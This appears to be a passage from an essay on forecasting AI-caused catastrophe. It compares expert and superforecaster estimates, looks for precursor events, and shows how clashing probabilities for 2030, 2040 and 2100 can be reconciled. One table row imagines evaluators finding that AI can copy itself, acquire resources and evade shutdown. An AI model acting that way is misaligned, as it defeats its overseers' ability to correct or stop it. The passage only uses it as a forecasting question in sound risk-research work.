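An observer who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would lower her probability that the experts were right from 50% to 49.995%. She would need about 3,500 independent tests of this strength to conclude that the superforecasters were twice as likely to be right. Even surviving the whole century would only lower her probability for the experts to about 49.3%, because the medians for 2100 were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

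Years without a catastrophe seriously test only those forecasts that give high probabilities for near dates. For example, a forecast of a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2030 implies a 70% chance of reaching that date without one.

Other events can give much stronger evidence about which forecasters are more accurate than humanity's survival to 2030 will. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, XPT superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3% and domain experts 8.6%. The result favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1, but it is evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress, and someone can be right about that and wrong about extinction. A precursor can test a 2100 figure only if forecasters disagree about its probability and its outcome would change their view of the catastrophe.

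### The search for precursors

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such events in the adversarial collaboration mentioned earlier, which ran in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the concerned and sceptical groups read, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise an opponent's view. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

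The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their figures, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In proportion, the group's fall is about as large as fourteen years without a catastrophe would produce at a constant yearly risk, so news can change a 2100 figure much faster than the passage of time does.

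For 33 short-term questions resolving by 2030, and a few longer-term ones, participants estimated the probability of the event and what their 2100 figure would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then inferred what the figure would be if it didn't. Here are the medians for some of the questions. Each column's median was calculated separately, so the figures in a row need not come from one participant or average out to any participant's overall forecast.

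| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: 2100 figure if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: 2100 figure if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
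| Major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median XPT superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. This question has a weakness as a test of the forecasts, because those people would themselves need other evidence to change their minds. Economic growth, often discussed as a warning sign, made no difference to the median member of either group.

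The question about evaluators did most to bring the groups together. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a sceptic they call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate rises to 30.5% and Blake's only to 0.22%, which widens the gap. If evaluators don't find them, Yael's estimate falls to 19.4%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the answer should close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

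Even that result depends on whose probability one uses. Yael gave the event a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, and the calculation uses a compromise of about 22%. At Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because under the reflection principle she can't expect to become less worried. At Blake's 15%, it shrinks to about 20.9, because he expects the evidence to bring Yael closer to his view.

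Questions chosen for each participant individually were more informative. Half the concerned group had at least one question that was at least 5% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe would happen, and for half the sceptics the figure was nearly 10%. A 5% question might lower a concerned forecaster's probability from 25% to about 6% if the event in the question happens, which has a one in five chance, and raise it to about 30% if it doesn't. An answer like that would change her forecast for 2100 far more than reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would.

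For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI and existential-risk experts and three superforecasters to find better questions. They asked each person for plausible events that would change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100, then for later events that would matter if the earlier ones happened. This gives a branching diagram, the "conditional tree" of the title. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters judged how informative the questions would be.

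The questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. One of the best asked whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like stop at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. It scored 3.55%, where 100% is the information gained from learning the final answer. The best website question scored 0.28%. The top question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths and the response being ineffective, scored 6.34%, but it doesn't resolve until 2050. The exact scores are unreliable because there were only eight judges, but they suggest that well-chosen questions can provide more information by 2030 while leaving most of the uncertainty about 2100.

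### Agreement over a thousand years

Some of the disagreement in the 2023 project was about dates. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being to a very low level.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
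| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group's probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Over the thousand years, and with a broader definition of catastrophe, the two groups put the risk at 40% and 30%. Much of this narrowing comes from the broader definition, which reduces the ratio to less than 5 even for 2100. The longer horizon then reduces it to 1.3.

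If none of these outcomes happens by 2100, the updating formula reverses the groups' positions, leaving the concerned group with only about a 6% risk over the following nine centuries and the sceptics with about a third. These figures are rough because medians for separate periods don't add up exactly. Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe should therefore reassure the people who are most worried now. It should reassure the sceptics less, because they expected most of the risk to come after 2100.

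Both groups expected AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%, so its arrival by then would not favour either group's forecasts. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. If humans are still clearly in charge after 2045, that will count against many of the concerned group's forecasts. This test comes 15 years after 2030.

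### Accuracy so far

Another approach is to check whether the people who do best on short-range questions tend to give high or low figures for 2100. If they do, we could then move towards their view. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2025 with the 38 XPT questions that had resolved. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

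Thirty-eight questions may be too few to reveal a modest relationship. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were also almost equally accurate, so there was little difference in skill to compare. The questions may also be a poor guide to how well people forecast catastrophes. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Forecasters who habitually expect little change score well on such questions, and they will also score well on catastrophe forecasts in every year before a catastrophe.

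Accuracy on AI questions alone might be more relevant to AI risk. On the Mathematical Olympiad and three tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts gave 24.6%. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because all four reflect faster progress than expected, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

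A forecaster who had expected the dangerous technology to arrive late should still respond to surprises like these. If she keeps her 14% risk on arrival but adopts the early-arrival dates, her 2040 figure more than quadruples, from 1.4% to 6.4%, while her 2100 figure rises by less than a third, from 10% to about 13%.

More XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, which both groups thought far more likely, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how far to trust either side's 2100 estimate if that side proves mostly right about AI in 2030.

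## Which figure should give way when they clash

A forecaster can find problems in her figures today by comparing them with one another. They may be in the wrong order, such as 3% by 2030 and 2% by 2040, in which case she must change at least one of them. Or they may be in order but imply a risk curve that she doesn't believe. For example, 0.1% by 2040 and 10% by 2100 break no rule of probability, but if she expects the dangerous technology by 2035, they leave almost no risk in the first few years after it arrives, and she may have no reason to think those years are safe.

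She can't tell from the ordering rule whether to lower the 3% or raise the 2%. In the second case, she could keep both figures and change her mind about the technology. To choose, she has to look at her evidence for each belief. If she shaded one figure to earn a better score, she should correct that one first.

### What supports each figure

People often have better evidence that something will happen than about when. The Japanese government committee publishes two models for the Nankai Trough. In the one where strain builds up steadily, the highest probability given for a large earthquake within fifty years is one and a half times the lowest, but for the first ten years it is more than a hundred times the lowest. A catastrophe forecaster may be in a similar position. If her 10% for 2100 rests on an argument that a technology will be hard to control, that figure may change little depending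 on whether the technology arrives in 2035 or 2055, but her figure for 2040 would change a great deal. On this view, she should keep the 10% and revise her figures for 2030 and 2040.

However, the earthquake forecasters have a record of past ruptures, and she has no comparable record. An argument that a technology is dangerous may support 3% and 10% equally well. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal quotes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 912 college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million. People whose answers depend so heavily on how the question is asked probably have no settled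 belief about 2100.

Some long-range figures are also high because the forecaster wants to be modest. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about volcanoes and puts a 5% chance on a giant eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A forecaster can check whether she is reasoning like Ed by estimating the chance over ten years instead of fifty. If she gives 5% again, her figure probably reflects her ignorance more than any view about the danger.

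The case for keeping the 2030 and 2040 figures is that she has more evidence for them. In 2027 she can find out which weapons exist, who controls them and what current AI systems can do. She also gets feedback on them sooner, so she can learn from her mistakes.

This advantage fades within a few years. She can use what she knows about 2027 to forecast 2028, but it is a poor guide to 2039, by which time the technology she fears may exist. The feedback is also weak, since a few years without a catastrophe hardly test a forecast of 0.1%. Experts disagree even about the near future. titotal describes a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction in the next five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

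An accurate near-term estimate also does little to limit the estimate for 2100. Even if a forecaster knows that the risk by 2030 is 0.01%, she has to lower her 10% for 2100 only if she believes the later years will be about as safe as the early ones.

If a forecaster worked out her 2030 figure from existing dangers, she should usually keep it when it clashes with a round number for 2100. She has less reason to keep her 2040 figure if she reached it by assuming that the world of 2027 would simply continue.

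### Whether figures for 2100 can constrain anything

A sceptic may say that 2100 figures are too poorly grounded to constrain any others. titotal thinks such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them, and gives an example where even good data help little. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years and found a clear statistical pattern in the number of deaths. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction from a terrorist attack in the next fifty years. But the data span about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. If the trend line curved down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower.

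This is a good reason not to derive a 2040 figure from a 2100 figure. If her range for 2100 runs from 0.01% to 10%, a constant hazard rate gives anything from 0.002% to 2% by 2040, so the range can't rule out a 2040 figure of 0.1%. But the ordering rule still applies to uncertain figures. If she is confident that the risk by 2040 is at least 1%, she must raise the bottom of her 2100 range to 1%. Near-term figures for extinction rest on no better data, so the same doubts apply to them. A sceptic can consistently refuse to give a figure for 2100, but it is inconsistent to dismiss other people's 2100 figures and then confidently give one in a million for 2040.

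### Moving to the nearest coherent figures

A forecaster whose figures are in the wrong order can also repair them mechanically, by moving to the coherent set closest to her original one. The blog post *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017) attributes this method to Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi and calls the idea behind it "minimal mutilation". Distance is usually measured as the sum of the squared changes.

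Take figures of 3% for 2030, 2% for 2040 and 5% for 2100. The smallest repair moves the first two to a common value x and leaves the 5% alone. The value of x that minimises

(x − 3)² + (x − 2)²

is 2.5, so the repaired figures are 2.5%, 2.5% and 5%. If the 2100 figure had been 2.2%, it would have had to move as well, and all three figures would have become 2.4%.

She can give more weight to a figure she trusts more. With weights v for 2030 and w for 2040, the common value is

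x = (3v + 2w) / (v + w)

If she trusts the 2030 figure three times as much, both figures become 2.75%. If she trusts the 2040 figure three times as much, they become 2.25%. According to *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, if each figure came from counting how often an event happened in a series of independent trials, its weight should be the number of trials. Nobody has run trials of a global catastrophe, so the forecaster has to choose the weights by judging which figure has better support, which is the question she hoped the method would answer.

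The measure of distance also matters, especially when the figures are very small. One alternative to squared changes averages the logarithms of the odds. For 3% and 2%, it gives 2.45%, close to the 2.5% that squared changes give. But for 1% by 2030 and 0.01% by 2040, squared changes give about 0.5% and the alternative gives 0.1%.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that under any proper scoring rule, an incoherent forecaster can find coherent figures that would score better whatever happens. They also prove that no coherent set of figures can be beaten in this way, so she can't use the scores to choose among coherent sets in advance. In their example, someone gives 95% to one event and 55% to a broader event that includes it. The nearest coherent figures are 75% and 75%, but 60% and 90% would also beat the original pair in every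 case. Under the Brier score, 60% and 90% do better than 75% and 75% if only the broader event happens, and worse otherwise.

If a forecaster reconciles two clashing figures by weighting them unequally, her score may not improve in every outcome. Suppose she has 3% for the earlier date and 2% for the later one, and changes both to 2.75% by giving the first figure three times the weight of the second. If no catastrophe happens by either date, her ordinary Brier total gets worse, rising from 0.0013 to about 0.0015. She is sure to improve only on a score that uses the same three-to-one weights.

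Mechanical repair, which replaces a forecaster's figures with the nearest coherent set, can't help the forecaster who gives 0.1% and 10%. Her figures are already coherent, so it leaves them unchanged.

### How well repair works in tests

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes tests of this kind of repair on five sets of forecasts. The forecasters included business students predicting share prices, basketball fans predicting the details of two games, and Houston homeowners answering questions about house prices and pollution. Each person estimated the probabilities of 34 events, 24 of which combined two simpler ones. Repairing each person's answers separately improved the average Brier score by 9% to 19%. For the share forecasts, it fell from 0.309 to 0.273, which is still worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time.

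The Brier score was certain to improve somewhat, because of the result that Predd and colleagues proved. A more informative measure, because it was not guaranteed to improve, is the gap between the average probability for events that happened and the average for events that didn't. This gap widened in all five sets, from 0.064 to 0.109 for the share forecasts, so the repaired figures separated the two kinds of event better.

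Other researchers have given more weight to people whose original answers needed less adjustment to become coherent. Collins, Mandel and colleagues report in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that this has improved group forecasts of sports, economics and US presidential elections. But they also found that it works less well when the question format makes coherence trivial, and that a person's coherence on one task is a poor predictor of their accuracy on another. When all three dates appear on one page, it is very easy to give probabilities that don't fall from one date to the next, so a forecaster who does this has given us little reason to trust her figure for 2100.

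Businesses face a similar problem when their monthly forecasts don't add up to their annual one. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies* (2015), Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues forecast each time scale separately, then adjust all the forecasts until they agree. They adjust forecasts with a larger expected error more. They tested the method on 2,184 economic and business series. For the monthly series, it reduced error by 22–33% in annual forecasts and 1–4% in monthly ones, though one choice of weights made some quarterly forecasts worse. On thirteen weekly series from UK accident and emergency departments, error fell by 17% for one week ahead and 43% for a full year, though the 43% figure comes from a single year.

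The same calculation works for a catastrophe forecast, because the interval probabilities should add up to the total. Suppose a forecaster gives 3% by 2040, 4% for a first catastrophe between 2041 and 2100, and 10% for the whole period. The parts add up to 7%, three points short of the total. If all three figures are equally trustworthy, each moves by one point, to 4%, 5% and 9%. Athanasopoulos and colleagues also offer a rule for cases with no record of past errors, which treats a total of two periods as having twice the error variance of each part. Under that rule, the figures become 3.75%, 4.75% and 8.5%.

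A simpler approach is to forecast only the short periods and add them up. Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024), in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*, show that for a standard family of statistical models, the best way to reconcile the forecasts amounts to this. But in one simulation by Athanasopoulos and colleagues, the monthly models missed a long-term trend. With twelve or more years of data, adding up their forecasts made the annual error 69–150% larger than forecasting the years directly. Similarly, a forecaster who judges each decade by present conditions can miss a rise in the hazard rate and get a 2100 figure that is far too low.

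These results may not carry over to a single rare event, because the gains are averages over hundreds or thousands of outcomes. If no catastrophe happens, moving from 3% and 2% to 2.5% and 2.5% improves the total Brier score by only 0.00005. The business forecasters can also estimate their likely errors from past errors. The rule for cases with no past errors assumes that mistakes about different periods are unrelated, but a forecaster who misjudges how dangerous a technology is will be wrong about every decade in the same direction.

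### An elicitation from start to finish

Asking the forecaster for her reasons takes longer than adjusting her figures, but it can deal with both kinds of clash. At the start of 2027, she gives a 10% probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and 0.1% for one by 2040. She also expects AI capable of causing such a catastrophe to exist by 2035.

The interviewer begins with definitions. They agree that the catastrophe is one in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and they date it to the day the death toll passes a tenth. He then asks what kind of AI she expects by 2035. She means AI that could cause this catastrophe. If she had meant a less dangerous kind, the clash might have disappeared. She gives a 20% chance that such AI exists by the end of 2030, 60% by 2035, 75% by 2040 and 95% by 2100.

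Next, he asks for the risk in each period, assuming no catastrophe has happened before that period begins. The last column shows her answers converted to average hazard rates.

| Period | Risk, given no catastrophe so far | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.01% | 0.0025% |
| 2031–2040 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 2041–2050 | 3% | 0.30% |
| 2051–2060 | 2% | 0.20% |
| 2061–2100 | 2% | 0.05% |

Multiplying the chances of getting through each period gives

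0.9999 × 0.9991 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.931

so her answers imply 6.9% by 2100, and she has said 10%. That is an outright contradiction, which her two original figures did not reveal.

An estimate that assumes "no catastrophe so far" should account for what that survival suggests about later risk. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Silver later accepted that this was a mistake. titotal thinks the likely error was ignoring the connections between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he first seemed. Likewise, a world that has lived with the technology until 2050 without a catastrophe is probably safer than it seemed in 2027. The interviewer asks her to allow for that, and she keeps her low figure for the years after 2060.

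He then points out that her estimates make the 2040s the most dangerous decade, with a yearly risk more than thirty times that of the 2030s. He asks why 2045 should be so much more dangerous than 2038, when the technology will probably exist in both years. She has no answer. She reached her 0.1% by thinking about the AI systems of 2027.

How much she has to change either figure depends on what she thinks will happen after the technology arrives. The table applies the two-stage model to her arrival dates, interpolating linearly between them. It shows what her 2040 figure should be if she keeps 10% for 2100, and what her 2100 figure should be if she keeps 0.1% for 2040.

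| After the technology arrives | 2040 figure if she keeps 10% for 2100 | 2100 figure if she keeps 0.1% for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe at once or never | 7.9% | 0.13% |
| Catastrophe five years later or never | 6.4% | 0.16% |
| Catastrophe ten years later or never | 2.2% | 0.46% |
| Same risk every year from then on | 1.1% | 1.0% |

No row is consistent with both 0.1% and 10%. She can keep both only by changing her view of the lag or the arrival date. With her current arrival dates, the lag would have to be nearly fourteen years. She might defend a long lag by arguing that AI can't kill on this scale until it runs most factories and power stations, and that companies will take more than a decade to hand these over.

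If she thinks any catastrophe would come as soon as the technology arrives, she has to cut the chance of arrival by 2040 from 75% to about 1%, and so give up the belief that it will come by 2035. If she instead assumes a ten-year lag between arrival and catastrophe, she can keep both figures and her 60% chance of arrival by 2035, and only has to cut the chance of arrival by 2030 from 20% to about 1%.

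She doesn't believe in a lag of ten years or more, and she has good reasons for her arrival dates. That leaves the figures themselves. She decides that the danger would continue from year to year once the technology existed, and would fall after 2050 as defences improved. She then answers the questions about each period again:

| Period | Revised risk, given no catastrophe so far | Risk per year | Cumulative probability at the end |
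|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 2031–2040 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 1.6% |
| 2041–2050 | 2.2% | 0.22% | 3.8% |
| 2051–2060 | 1.5% | 0.15% | 5.2% |
| 2061–2100 | 2.5% | 0.06% | 7.6% |

The 2040s are still the most dangerous decade, but their yearly risk is now only about one and a half times that of the 2030s. Her arrival dates can explain nearly all of this rise, because they imply that the technology is more likely to exist throughout the 2040s than throughout the 2030s.

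The interviewer asks whether she accepts 7.6% in place of 10%. If she still believed the 10%, she would have to say which period she thought was riskier than she had assumed, and why. She can't, and admits that she chose 10% partly because it was a round number she had often heard. She settles on about 1.6% for 2040, sixteen times her original 0.1%, and 8% for 2100, a fifth below her original 10%. Another forecaster could answer the same questions and keep both original figures if she had a good argument that the technology would be harmless for its first fourteen years.
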